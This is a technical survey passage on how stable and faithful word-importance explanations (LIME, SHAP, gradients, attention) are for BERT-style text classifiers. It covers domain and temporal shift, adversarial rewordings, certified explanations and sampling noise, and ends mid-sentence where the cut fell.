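All these tests compare two versions of one text. With atypical texts, researchers can only test whether explanations are as faithful as they are on familiar ones. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) trained BERT on one kind of review and tested it on others. They used three collections of film and business reviews and Amazon reviews from three product categories, for 12 combinations of training data and unfamiliar test data.

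They measured faithfulness with versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency for which higher is better. Normalised comprehensiveness divides the fall in the output after removing the top words $r$ by the fall after replacing the entire text with the all-zero input $b$:

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\, f(x) - f(x \setminus r)\big)}{\max\big(0,\, f(x) - f(b)\big)}$$

Normalisation corrects for differences in the model's initial confidence. In the invented review, removing "wonderful" lowers the output by 0.45 without the random string and by 0.25 with it. If the model outputs 0.50 for the all-zero input, the normalised value is 1 in both cases.

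Chrysostomou and Aletras had expected explanations to become less faithful in unfamiliar domains, but the measured values were often higher. They call this misleading, because random importance scores improved as well. For a model trained on Yelp's business reviews, they compared random scores with DeepLift, which scores words by how much each neuron's activation differs from its activation on a baseline input:

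| Test texts | DeepLift | Random scores | DeepLift divided by random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews (familiar) | 0.16 | 0.12 | 1.33 |
| Short film reviews | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.24 |
| Long film reviews | 0.23 | 0.19 | 1.21 |

Random scores contain no information about the model, so their rise must come from the model or the texts. A likely reason is that predictions on unfamiliar texts are more fragile and fall further whichever words are removed. DeepLift's apparent improvement disappears when compared with random scores, because its advantage over them is 0.04 in every row and the ratio between the two falls slightly.

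The best method in the study was scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. It beat random scores in every domain. Its comprehensiveness was higher on unfamiliar texts than on familiar ones in 7 of the 12 combinations, but the same was true of random scores in 10. The ratio of scaled attention's comprehensiveness to that of random scores showed no general trend, rising in five combinations, falling in five and staying practically the same in two. The largest fall, from 3.0 to 1.7, occurred when a model trained on long film reviews received short ones, even though scaled attention's raw comprehensiveness dropped only from 0.48 to 0.46.

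Other methods sometimes did worse than random importance scores. For a model trained on musical instrument reviews and tested on grocery reviews, random scores reached a comprehensiveness of 0.27, compared with 0.25 for DeepLift and 0.22 for plain attention.

Rationale models mostly predicted about as well as models that read the full text, but the share of text they selected varied considerably. One trained on long film reviews selected 1.9% of the words in those reviews and 16.8% in short ones. Other rationale models always select a fixed share. One of these, trained on Yelp and using scaled attention to select 10% of the words, reached an F1 of only 59.3 on short film reviews, against 86.8 for the full-text model. In a 20-word sentence, 10% is two words, so the low score may be due to selecting too few words rather than the wrong ones.

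These texts are only mildly atypical. They are all reviews, and the full-text BERT models trained on film or Yelp reviews still reached an F1 of at least 84 on the others. We cannot tell from these results how explanations behave when a review classifier receives a contract or a doctor's note.

### Texts from a later time

Texts can also become atypical as language and topics change. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, trained BERT on older texts and tested it on texts from the same period and from two later ones. They compared eight explanation methods on six datasets, and divided every result by that of random scores. These are their values for scaled attention, which was again the strongest method overall:

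| Dataset | F1, same period → latest | Comprehensiveness relative to random, same period → latest |
|---|---|---|
| AG News | 89.1 → 85.5 | 2.95 → 3.08 |
| X-FACT (short claims) | 38.2 → 38.2 | 1.64 → 1.58 |
| FactCheck (misinformation) | 71.1 → 73.5 | 2.85 → 1.06 |
| Amazon digital music | 69.3 → 58.2 | 2.71 → 2.52 |
| Amazon groceries | 69.6 → 68.1 | 2.14 → 2.12 |
| Yelp | 60.3 → 61.0 | 2.52 → 2.27 |

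In most datasets, the explanations changed little. The exception is FactCheck, where they became hardly better than random although the model's predictions did not get worse. In the middle period, the ratio was slightly below 1, at 0.99. With digital music, the F1 fell by 11 points, but the explanations kept most of their advantage. A developer who monitors only accuracy could therefore miss a serious loss of faithfulness.

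Time may not be the only reason for the fall on FactCheck. When Zhao and colleagues trained and tested on a mixture of all periods, the ratio was 4.67, compared with 2.85 for older texts alone. For digital music, the ratio was 1.61 with the mixture and 2.71 with older texts alone. Because the ratio varies this much between training sets, researchers need to test several different splits of the data before attributing a change to new words or topics.

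The researchers also doubt sufficiency as a measure. They trained a second classifier to reproduce BERT's predictions from the top words alone. On the later Yelp reviews, it matched about 80% of BERT's predictions when given DeepLift's words but only 55% when given gradient × input's, even though gradient × input scored better on sufficiency. However, the two tests measure different things, because the second classifier was trained on such fragments and the original BERT was not.

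## Worst-case tests and guarantees

Tests with random typing errors measure how an explanation usually reacts to noise. A worst-case test searches for the small change in wording that alters the explanation most while the prediction stays the same. The two tests can give very different results. Suppose ten of eleven possible substitutes for "film" in "The film was wonderful" move the importance score of "wonderful" by 0.02, and the eleventh moves it by 0.20. The average change is 0.036, less than a fifth of the worst change.

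Let $N(x)$ be the permitted versions of text $x$ that keep its label, and $D$ a distance between two lists of scores:

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x} \in N(x)}\, D\big(\mathbf{a}(x), \mathbf{a}(\tilde{x})\big), \qquad \text{worst case} = \max_{\tilde{x} \in N(x)} D\big(\mathbf{a}(x), \mathbf{a}(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Worst-case results matter most where someone might deliberately reword a text to hide what a model relies on. Unlike the flip rates under ordinary noise, they do not estimate how often a reader will encounter an unstable explanation.

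### How the search works

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, presented a search called TextExplanationFooler. Other searches differ in detail but follow much the same steps:

1. Rank the words. The program replaces each word in turn with an all-zero embedding and recomputes the explanation. The words whose replacement changes it most come first.
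2. Propose substitutes, here up to 15 words per position that have similar embeddings and the same part of speech.
3. Discard every substitute that changes the predicted class.
4. Keep the substitute that changes the explanation most, then go on to the next word until the permitted share of words is used up.

For a 20-word text with two replacements, there are 190 pairs of positions and 225 pairs of substitutes for each, or 42,750 possible versions. The search computes only about 50 explanations, 20 for the ranking and 30 for the substitutes, so it can miss the worst version and underestimate the instability.

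Ivankay and colleagues also tested the search with random choices. Ranking the words at random made it only slightly less effective, but choosing the substitutes at random made it almost as weak as a fully random attack. The choice of substitute therefore mattered more than the choice of which word to replace.

TextExplanationFooler does not allow insertions or deletions because they change the length of the text. It therefore does not test the effect of adding a nonsense token such as "xqzvt" to a review, and its results apply to outliers only where a substitute word is itself unusual.

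### Dividing by the change in the text

A large change in the explanation is less surprising if the text has also changed a lot. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, therefore divide one change by the other:

$$k(x) = \max_{\tilde{x} \in N(x)} \frac{D\big(\mathbf{a}(x), \mathbf{a}(\tilde{x})\big)}{d(x, \tilde{x})}$$

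The definition is modelled on the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. A high $k$ means an unstable explanation. The numerator is $(1-r)/2$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores. One version of the denominator is $1-S$, where $S$ is the similarity of the two texts, from 0 to 1, according to a model that turns sentences into vectors.

These invented values show the calculation for two altered versions of a review:

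| Substitute | $r$ | Explanation change | $S$ | Text change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common synonym | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Random string | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2 |

The random string changes the explanation twice as much but has a ratio one fifth as large, so the synonym would set $k$ at 10. This is sensible for finding changes that a reader would not notice. It is a drawback for outliers, because a conspicuous token can ruin an explanation and still produce a low ratio.

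Another version of the denominator measures the text change as the relative increase in perplexity, which is a measure of how poorly a language model, in this case GPT-2, predicts a text. An outlier usually raises perplexity sharply, which again lowers the ratio. The ratio also has no clear meaning when a substitute makes the text more predictable, because the text change becomes negative.

### What the searches found in BERT-sized models

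Most of the published figures date from 2021 and 2022 and are for classifiers no larger than BERT or RoBERTa, so they are not estimates for the large language models of 2026.

Ivankay and colleagues tested TextExplanationFooler on five datasets and six types of classifier, from small convolutional networks to RoBERTa. In every combination, it lowered the correlation between the original and new scores more than random substitution did. In one news item, the correlation for integrated gradients fell to −0.07, although the classifier's confidence only fell from 0.99 to 0.97. Attention weights in transformers were more stable than the other explanations, though in BERT they were less stable in later layers than in earlier ones. Substitutes found for one model also changed other models' explanations, though less strongly.

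*Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* reports the highest failure rate. It used integrated gradients to explain a RoBERTa classifier's predictions on 872 sentences from film reviews. An attack succeeded if the label stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the importance scores before and after the attack fell below a threshold.

| Change | Average number of words changed | Successful attacks |
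|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 1.8 | 86.0% |
| Synonym | 1.6 | 67.1% |
| Different inflection | 2.0 | 39.5% |
| Deletion | 3.0 | 32.1% |

The misspellings provide direct evidence about outlier tokens. Many come from a collection of real human errors, such as "seens" for "scenes", and the rest imitate typing errors. But the comparison with deletion is unfair, because the study misspelled the words with the highest scores and deleted those with the lowest. The study also mentions a similarity threshold of 0.6 for misspellings and 0.5 for deletions, so the test may have been stricter for deletions.

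Averaging the scores of a misspelled word's fragments can lower its score, but this alone cannot explain the 86%. If averaging divides the scores of the misspelled words by $m$ and all other scores stay the same, the cosine similarity cannot fall below

$$\frac{2\sqrt{m}}{1+m}$$

With three fragments per word, the limit is 0.87. It takes nine fragments to reach 0.6, so in most of these sentences the scores of other words must have changed too.

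As in other tests that check only the label, a change in the explanation may be correct, because a classifier that no longer recognises the misspelled word has to rely on the rest of the sentence.

*On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* uses a stricter condition. Its search replaces words with synonyms only as long as the output score changes by less than a set amount. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Can We Really Trust Explanations?*, returned to the plain label condition but fixed the number of replaced words. Both tested BERT on short film reviews and measured the rank correlation between the scores before and after the change:

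| Explanation method | Search with a limit on the output change | Search with one replaced word |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.85 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| SmoothGrad | not tested | 0.55 |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Gradient × input | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Random scores | −0.34 | not tested |

The two studies' results for the "vanilla gradient" seem to contradict each other because the studies use the name for different methods. In the first study it means the size of the gradient, which is among the most stable methods. Yang and colleagues use it for gradient × input, which is the least stable in their study. Under either search, gradient × input was the least stable real method on these reviews.

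The two studies do disagree about LIME. Yang and colleagues found it the most stable of five methods, but in the other study its correlation was 0.46 on short film reviews and 0.002 on Yelp reviews. Random sampling may be part of the reason. Two sets of random scores have an average correlation of 0, yet random scores reached −0.34 because the search picks the worst of many attempts. In a 20-word text, such correlations have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$, and the lowest of 15 independent attempts averages about −0.40. LIME also samples at random, so a search can pick a low correlation that comes from an unlucky sample rather than from the new word. Explaining the unchanged text the same number of times and taking the worst result would show how much of the instability comes from sampling.

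High stability also did not go together with high faithfulness. On the Yelp reviews, LIME had the best comprehensiveness of all methods (0.511), although its correlation was almost zero. The most stable method, which measures how far each embedding moves when a program lowers the model's confidence in small steps, reached only 0.285. Comprehensiveness depends on artificial inputs, so these scores don't settle which method is better.

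### Are the substitutes themselves unusual?

Ivankay and colleagues listed the replacements that TextExplanationFooler made most often. It replaced "film" with "cinematographic" or "cine", "new" with "nouvelle", "oil" with "tar" and "said" with "avowed". These are real words, but most of them would be outliers in the sentences where they ended up. Replacing each listed word wherever it occurred was enough to disturb explanations, even without a search.

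TransformerExplanationAttack, the search that Ivankay and colleagues developed to estimate $k$, takes its substitutes from a language model that predicts which words fit the context. Compared with TextExplanationFooler, it produced texts that were more fluent, as measured by the increase in perplexity, had fewer new grammatical errors and were at least as similar in meaning to the originals. Its texts also changed the explanations more. For most models and explanation methods, the area under the curve of $k$, plotted against the share of words replaced, was larger by roughly 30% to 50% with sentence similarity in the denominator and by 50% to 150% with perplexity.

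Odd words are therefore not necessary to disturb an explanation. Three examples from the study show the difference between the two searches, with $r$ again the correlation between old and new scores:

| Original | More fluent substitute | $r$ | $k$ | Odd substitute | $r$ | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "press the delete key" | "hit" for "press" | −0.05 | 30 | "newspaper" for "press" | 0.60 | 1.1 |
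| News about new wi-fi chips | "wireless" for "new" | 0.27 | 20 | "nouveau" for "new" | 0.28 | 4 |
| Sports news about a winning streak | "steelers" for "streak" | 0.02 | 14.9 | "wave" for "streak" | 0.22 | 3.4 |

The searches also changed other words in the two news items. In the item about chips, both versions changed the explanation equally, and $k$ is five times as high for the fluent version only because the sentence encoder gave that text a higher similarity score with the original.

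A fluent substitute can fit the context but change the meaning, which is why *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* rejected BERT as a source of synonyms. "Steelers", the name of an American football team, gives a classifier new evidence that the article is about sport. "Wireless" does the same for technology, and it raised the classifier's confidence in that class from 0.78 to 0.95. This is a change of 1.7 in log-odds, almost as large as the effect of "xqzvt" in the running example. A faithful explanation should give such words high scores, so part of the apparent fragility to fluent rewording may be a correct reaction to new content. Replacing "press" with "hit" is a better example of real fragility, since the meaning hardly changes.

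Yang and colleagues had four postgraduates rate how similar in meaning the altered texts were to the originals, on a scale from 1 to 3. For the texts used to test LIME on short film reviews, the average rating fell from 2.75 with one replaced word to 2.23 with three. Results with several replacements therefore reflect changes in meaning as well as wording.

There is evidence that explanations are fragile to both odd words and fluent substitutes, but the evidence from misspellings for odd words is clearer than the evidence from searches for fluent ones. To compare the two properly, a study would have to put an odd and a fluent substitute in the same position, choose pairs that change the output equally, and report the correlations for each separately.

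### How the similarity measure changes the result

Two studies of the same texts and explanations can reach opposite conclusions if they compare the lists of scores differently. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, using LIME explanations of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. In one example, a patient describes heartburn and vomiting. The search changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked", and "heartburn" remained the top word. The similarity between the explanations before and after the changes was 0.75 by one measure, 0.50 by another and 0.10 by a third.

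The measures were:

- The Jaccard index, which is the share of all distinct words that appear in both lists.
- Spearman's footrule, which adds up how many places each word has moved.
- Rank-biased overlap, which compares the top word, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and gives more weight to the top of the list. A parameter $p$ sets how quickly the weight falls, with a lower $p$ concentrating it on the first few words.
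- A measure that the study calls Kendall's tau.

The study's printed formula for "Kendall's tau" counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. The standard Kendall measure counts the pairs of words whose order is reversed. If the last of four words moves to the front, all four positions differ, but only three of the six pairs are reversed. The study's harsh criticism of "Kendall's tau" therefore applies to position counting and not necessarily to the standard measure.

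Burger and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the similarity fell to a chosen threshold. They also recalculated the results with a correction for synonyms. If "puked" replaces "vomit", an ordinary measure treats "vomit" as lost, whereas the corrected one treats the two words as partly equal. With a threshold of 50%, the success rates on descriptions of medical symptoms were:

| Measure | Ordinary version | With synonym correction |
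|---|---|---|
| Position counting ("Kendall") | 100% | 96% |
| Jaccard index | 98% | 8% |
| Spearman's footrule | 92% | 0% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.5$ | 24% | 24% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.7$ | 20% | 12% |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$ | 8% | 0% |

LIME looks completely unreliable in the first row and fairly stable in the last. Burger and colleagues attribute the near-certain success of the "Kendall" attacks mostly to LIME's sampling noise rather than to the new words. They recommend rank-biased overlap as a compromise, though its parameter has to be adjusted to suit the threshold.

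The correction may go too far. It measures synonymy with word embeddings, which, according to the study, can assign some similarity even to "good" and "frog". It also rescored attacks optimised for the ordinary measures, and a new search optimised for the corrected measures might succeed more often. The correction makes little difference for a random string such as "xqzvt", which has no synonyms.

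Searching for a lower similarity also produced stranger texts. At a threshold of 60%, the only change to one description was that "pain relievers" became "agony relievers". At 30%, the patient had "strived" to take them, but "they don't appears to aiding much". A strict definition of an unstable explanation can therefore lead to tests on broken English rather than small rewordings.

### Words that fix the prediction

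A search that finds no harmful change does not prove that none exists. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, look for a proof. Their explanation is a set of words $E$ that is enough to secure the prediction whatever happens to the other words within set limits. Let $B(e_i)$ be the permitted replacements for the embedding $e_i$, and $\hat{y}$ the predicted class. The set must satisfy

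$$\hat{y}(\tilde{e}) = \hat{y}(e) \quad \text{whenever} \quad \tilde{e}_i = e_i \text{ for } i \in E \ \text{ and } \ \tilde{e}_i \in B(e_i) \text{ for } i \notin E$$

The whole text always satisfies this condition, because it leaves nothing that can change. The method therefore searches for the set that minimizes an objective, in the simplest case the number of words.

La Malfa and colleagues define the limits in two ways. The first allows every embedding within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original. The second takes the $k$ words whose embeddings are closest to the original and allows every point in the smallest box that contains those embeddings, including points that match no word.

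A verification program checks each candidate set of words and either proves that the prediction is safe or returns a counterexample. Any valid explanation must contain at least one of the words that the counterexample changed. Suppose one counterexample for "The film was wonderful" changes "film" and "wonderful", and another changes "was" and "wonderful". The smallest set that includes a word from both is "wonderful". The program tests this set next and continues until it finds one it can prove safe.

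The guarantee is strict but takes a lot of computation. The experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks, which are much simpler than transformers, and texts of up to 100 words. For the phrase "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest safe set at $\epsilon = 0.1$ was already the entire phrase, which is correct but uninformative as an explanation. On the same tasks, the word sets from Anchors often failed the robustness check, though the method can repair them by adding the fewest words needed.

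La Malfa and colleagues detect bias by forbidding certain words from the explanation. If no safe set exists without those words, then changing only them within the limits can change the prediction. A developer could forbid an outlier already in the text, such as "xqzvt", to learn whether the classifier's decision depends on it in this sense. The result would depend on the permitted replacements, and a random string has no natural ones. If its nearest neighbours are far away, as Li and colleagues found for rare words in BERT, the box around them is large, and the decision is more likely to depend on the string in this sense.

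The guarantee does not cover an inserted outlier, because it assumes a text of fixed length and inserting a word shifts the words after it to new positions. Appending a word in place of padding would be covered only if the permitted replacements for the padding token included that word.

### Soft stability

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, ask for less than a proof about every case, which makes the method usable with any classifier. They keep the highest-scoring words, in their experiments the top 25%, and mask the rest. Then they reveal up to $r$ of the masked words and check whether the prediction changes. With $\alpha$ for the selected words and $\Delta_r(\alpha)$ for all selections that add at most $r$ words, the stability rate is

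$$\tau_r = \Pr_{\alpha' \sim \Delta_r(\alpha)}\big[\hat{y}(x \odot \alpha') = \hat{y}(x \odot \alpha)\big]$$

where $x \odot \alpha$ is the text with only the selected words visible. An explanation is hard stable if the rate is exactly 1, so that no such addition changes the prediction. Soft stability reports the rate itself.

Suppose an explanation selects five words of a 20-word text and masks the other 15. With $r = 2$, up to two masked words can be added back, which gives 1 + 15 + 105 = 121 possible selections. If one of the masked words is an outlier that changes the prediction whenever it is visible, it appears in 15 of the 121 selections, and the stability rate is 88%. In a 100-word text with 75 words masked, it would appear in 75 of 2,851 selections, and the rate would be 97%. A high rate in a long text can therefore hide a single outlier that changes the prediction whenever it is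 visible.

Checking every selection takes too long for larger $r$, so Jin and colleagues draw $N$ of them at random and report the share that keeps the prediction. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true value, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

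If every sampled selection keeps the prediction, a smaller sample is enough for a second guarantee, that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all selections would change it:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Error probability $\delta$ | Samples to estimate the rate | Samples if none may change the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 150 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 738 | 59 |
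| 0.01 | 0.05 | 18,445 | 299 |

The number of random selections needed depends on the required precision but not on the length of the text. The second guarantee is called certified hard stability, but it allows exceptions. In the 100-word text, 59 random selections would all miss the outlier about 21% of the time, and the explanation would pass even though adding one word can change the prediction.

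Jin and colleagues applied the method to image models and to RoBERTa, using 10,653 texts from six tasks based on tweets. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP had the highest stability rates, and all methods did better than random scores. For RoBERTa, the differences between methods were less clear. The rates improved when the researchers averaged the classifier's output over copies with random words masked, and mild averaging reduced accuracy only slightly. However, the guarantee then applies to the averaged classifier instead of the original one.

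### What a guarantee for outliers would need

Both methods certify the prediction given the selected words, but not that the scores are steady. If "wonderful" is the only selected word, the guarantee is the same whether it scored 0.45 or 0.25. Soft stability also does not require the selected words to lead to the original prediction, because it compares predictions on the revealed texts with the prediction on the selection, not on the full text. A selection that leads to the wrong class can therefore have a stability rate of 1.

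Soft stability also does not cover inserted outliers, since it reveals only words that the text already contains. But its sampling procedure would work for them, because Hoeffding's inequality needs nothing more than independent trials with a yes-or-no result. A developer could insert a randomly chosen string at a random position, recompute the explanation, and record whether the scores of the original words stayed within a distance $c$:

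$$\tau = \Pr_{o}\big[D\big(\mathbf{a}(x), \mathbf{a}(x + o)\big) \le c\big]$$

Here $x + o$ is the text with the string $o$ inserted, and $D$ compares only the words that both texts share. For a 20-word text and 150 insertions of a single-token string, this would take about 3,300 model runs with leave-one-out, compared with about 150 for soft stability. For LIME, the trials would also have to include its random sampling.

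The guarantee would hold only for this text and for strings drawn in the same way. Sampling random letters would not test product codes or rare drug names, and with a rate of 95%, an attacker could still find a string in the remaining 5%.

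## Whether the model or the explanation method is the unstable part

If the importance score of "wonderful" falls after someone adds "xqzvt" to the review, the classifier may be using the word differently, in which case the lower score is correct. Or the string may have distorted the explanation method's estimate. Methods that draw random samples, such as LIME, might also give a different score on a second run of the original review, without the added string.

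These causes can act together. Let $u_i$ be the true contribution of word $i$, $b_i$ the method's systematic error and $\epsilon_i$ the random error of a single run, so that the score is $a_i = u_i + b_i + \epsilon_i$. The change in the score is then

$$a_i' - a_i = \underbrace{(u_i' - u_i)}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{(b_i' - b_i)}_{\text{method}} + \underbrace{(\epsilon_i' - \epsilon_i)}_{\text{sampling}}$$

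Suppose a method's score for "wonderful" falls from 0.47 to 0.21 in one run, while its average over many runs falls from 0.46 to 0.23. If a word's true contribution is the effect of removing it, and that effect falls by 0.20, then the model accounts for 0.20 of the 0.26 drop, the method for 0.03 and sampling for 0.03. Rerunning the method measures the sampling part, but the model's part and the method's part are harder to separate because the true contributions are usually unknown. High flip rates with unchanged labels don't show that the method is the unstable part, since Ju and colleagues showed that a model can keep its label while relying on different words.

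### Adding noise to the outputs instead of the text

LIME and the usual programs for Shapley values need only the model's output probabilities. Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, used this fact to test such methods apart from the model. They left the text unchanged, added random noise $\varepsilon_k$ to the probability of each class $k$, and rescaled the results to add up to one:

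$$\tilde{P}(k \mid x) = \frac{P(k \mid x) + \varepsilon_k}{\sum_j \big[P(j \mid x) + \varepsilon_j\big]}$$

For comparison, they added noise to the word embeddings, which affects the explanation only through the model. They used five levels of each kind of noise, chosen so that accuracy was similar at each level. They tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling, each on a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. The texts were long and short film reviews, news items, and questions sorted into six types.

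Adding noise to the outputs did not change the rank correlation or the overlap of the top five words at any noise level for any of the three methods, but both measures fell as noise on the embeddings increased. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model is more likely than the explanation method to be the main source of fragile explanations.

Tang and colleagues also simulated the regression inside LIME to see how much it magnifies errors in the outputs, which is usually measured by the condition number. If the condition number is 7 and the linear model fits well, a 1% error in the outputs can change the scores by at most about 7%. In 500 simulations with texts of 20 words, the condition number was always between 5 and 7, far below the 30 that they take as the limit for a stable calculation.

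The main experiment may have been unable to detect a fragile method. In the published formula, the noise differs between classes but not between texts. If the real text and all its thinned copies receive the same noise, and $E$ is the sum of the noise over all classes, the output for the predicted class $\hat{y}$ changes from $P$ to

$$\tilde{P} = \frac{P + \varepsilon_{\hat{y}}}{1 + E}$$

This shifts and scales all outputs in the same way. Every importance score is divided by $1 + E$, so the ranking of the words by importance cannot change as long as $1 + E$ is positive.

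The constant results would be surprising if each copy received its own noise instead. The strongest noise had a standard deviation of 1, which is the full range of a probability. With the 200 copies that Tang and colleagues used for LIME, each score would have a random error of roughly $2/\sqrt{200} = 0.14$, which should reorder most of the words in a film review.

The design is also of little use for studying outlier tokens. Noise on the embeddings changes every word slightly, while "xqzvt" leaves the other words' embeddings unchanged. The string also appears in about half of LIME's copies, and the classifier may react to it differently depending on which other words are missing. Noise on the outputs does not reproduce this. The study did not test gradient-based methods either, whose scores can change even when the outputs for all real texts stay the same.

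Artificial inputs also blur the line between the two causes, because the model produces the odd output but the explanation method chose the text.

### The same text in different models

Another way to separate the causes is to keep the text the same and change the model. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random initialization of their final layers. They used four encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and four datasets: financial news, short and long film reviews, and biographies from which the model had to predict a profession. The two models in a pair agreed on 88% to 98% of predictions. A third model had the same encoder as the first but random final layers, so it had not learned the task.

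For texts where both models predicted the same class, the researchers compared the top 25% of tokens with the Jaccard index. Two random selections would reach about 14% on this measure. The averages over all 16 combinations of encoder and dataset were:

| Method | Two trained models | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
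| Kernel SHAP | 65% | 29% |

For one film review that both models classified as positive, their top tokens overlapped by only 20%. The first model's top tokens included "substance" and "coloring", and the second's included "suspense" and fragments of "deftly".

Zafar and colleagues expected two models with the same predictions to have the same explanations. This Model Assumption fails if a review contains several words of praise and each model relies on different ones. The paper names such redundancy as a possible cause of the differing explanations. Such differences are therefore weak evidence against the explanation methods. Artificial inputs may also account for some of them, because a model's output on unfamiliar text can depend heavily on its initialisation.

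The comparison with the untrained model casts more doubt on the explanation methods. When tokens were ranked by gradient size, a trained model and an untrained one shared as many top tokens as two trained models did. However, the untrained model had exactly the same encoder as the first trained model, while training could change the upper encoder layers of the second trained model. The gradient-based scores may therefore mostly reflect the shared encoder. Only Kernel SHAP clearly distinguished between trained and untrained models.

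The study shows that an effect found in one classifier may not recur in another with the same accuracy. None of its texts contained deliberate outliers, so it did not test how explanations of an unusual token such as "xqzvt" would differ between models.

In the more recent *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) measured this variation without any sampling noise. They trained 200 models per dataset with different random seeds. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network to the tokens and always gives the same scores for the same model and text. Their measure is the average correlation between one model's explanation and the mean explanation of the others.

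When every ten-word sentence contained either "John" or "James" and the name decided the class, the correlation was almost perfect. The researchers then replaced "James" with random words, so that the class depended only on whether "John" appeared. For sentences without "John", the correlation fell to about 0.7. Explanations may therefore look much more stable in an outlier test when the text contains one decisive word than when it doesn't.

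The replacement words often did not fit the sentence, so they were outlier tokens. On average, the highest scores in such sentences were near the beginning, near the end and around the replaced word. The odd words may have raised the scores around them, but they replaced names, so the models may instead have learned to rely on that position. Using replacement words that fit the sentence would help to distinguish the two explanations.

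### Scoring sentences instead of tokens

If single tokens are too small a unit for stable scores, larger units might help. *More Than Words*, a follow-up by Zafar and other researchers, repeated both comparisons with whole sentences. It used the same four types of encoder on long film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. The result depended on the method and the test:

| Method | Overlap between two trained models | Overlap between trained and untrained model |
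|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Better for sentences in 8 of 12 cases | Better for sentences in 10 of 12 cases |
| Integrated gradients | Better for sentences in most cases | Worse for sentences in 10 of 12 cases |

"Better" means a higher overlap in the first comparison and a lower one in the second. SHAP did worse with sentences only for the four models for Wikipedia articles, which average 117 sentences.

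A text has far fewer sentences than tokens, and this alone affects the second comparison. For BERT on film reviews, the trained and untrained models shared no top sentence in 49% of the reviews. The reviews have ten sentences on average. If the top 25% means two of ten, two random selections share no sentence 62% of the time, and if it means three, 29% of the time. A complete lack of overlap is therefore not strong evidence that SHAP detected the difference between the models.

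*More Than Words* also includes ten runs of SHAP on the same text and model. The median overlap between runs was 12 to 67 percentage points higher when SHAP removed whole sentences than when it removed tokens. Adding up token scores to get sentence scores changed the overlap by −17 to +13 points, and most of the changes were negative. The improvement thus came from having fewer units to sample, which reduces the random error.

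Scoring whole sentences gains this stability but loses detail about outliers. A sentence score combines "xqzvt" with the words around it, so a reader can no longer tell whether the string or "wonderful" made the sentence important. A one-sentence review would have only one score.

### How much the scores change on a second run

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured sampling noise directly. They explained a BERT classifier's predictions for 500 Yelp reviews five times each, changing only the random seed:

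| Method | Rank correlation between runs | Shared words in the top 5 | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.43 | 2 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123 |
| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 184 |

Shapley sampling needs one model run per word for each order, so 25 orders of a 150-word review take 3,750 model runs. Longer texts generally had less stable rankings. With 25 samples, Kernel SHAP's average squared difference between runs rounded to 0.00 even though its ranking of the words was almost random. Reporting only such a distance could therefore hide the noise entirely.

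LIME's explanations can also change when the model and the text stay the same. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) varied only the number of copies of the text, each with some words removed, that LIME uses. The default is 5,000, and they tried values between 1,000 and 7,000. The average similarity to the default explanation was 82% and 84% on two datasets and 71.5% on long film reviews. Burger, Chen and Le argue that an earlier study of reworded texts, which used only 500 copies, greatly overestimated LIME's sensitivity to rewording. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) repeats this criticism.

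### How far down a ranking is reliable

Sampling noise does not affect all ranks equally. The top word may be the same in every run while the words below it keep changing places. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, proposed a way to find the depth at which a ranking stops being reliable. They run an explanation method 50 times on the same input and estimate the distribution $p_i$ of each feature's scores. They then rank the features by their average scores and measure how far the distributions of neighbours in the ranking overlap:

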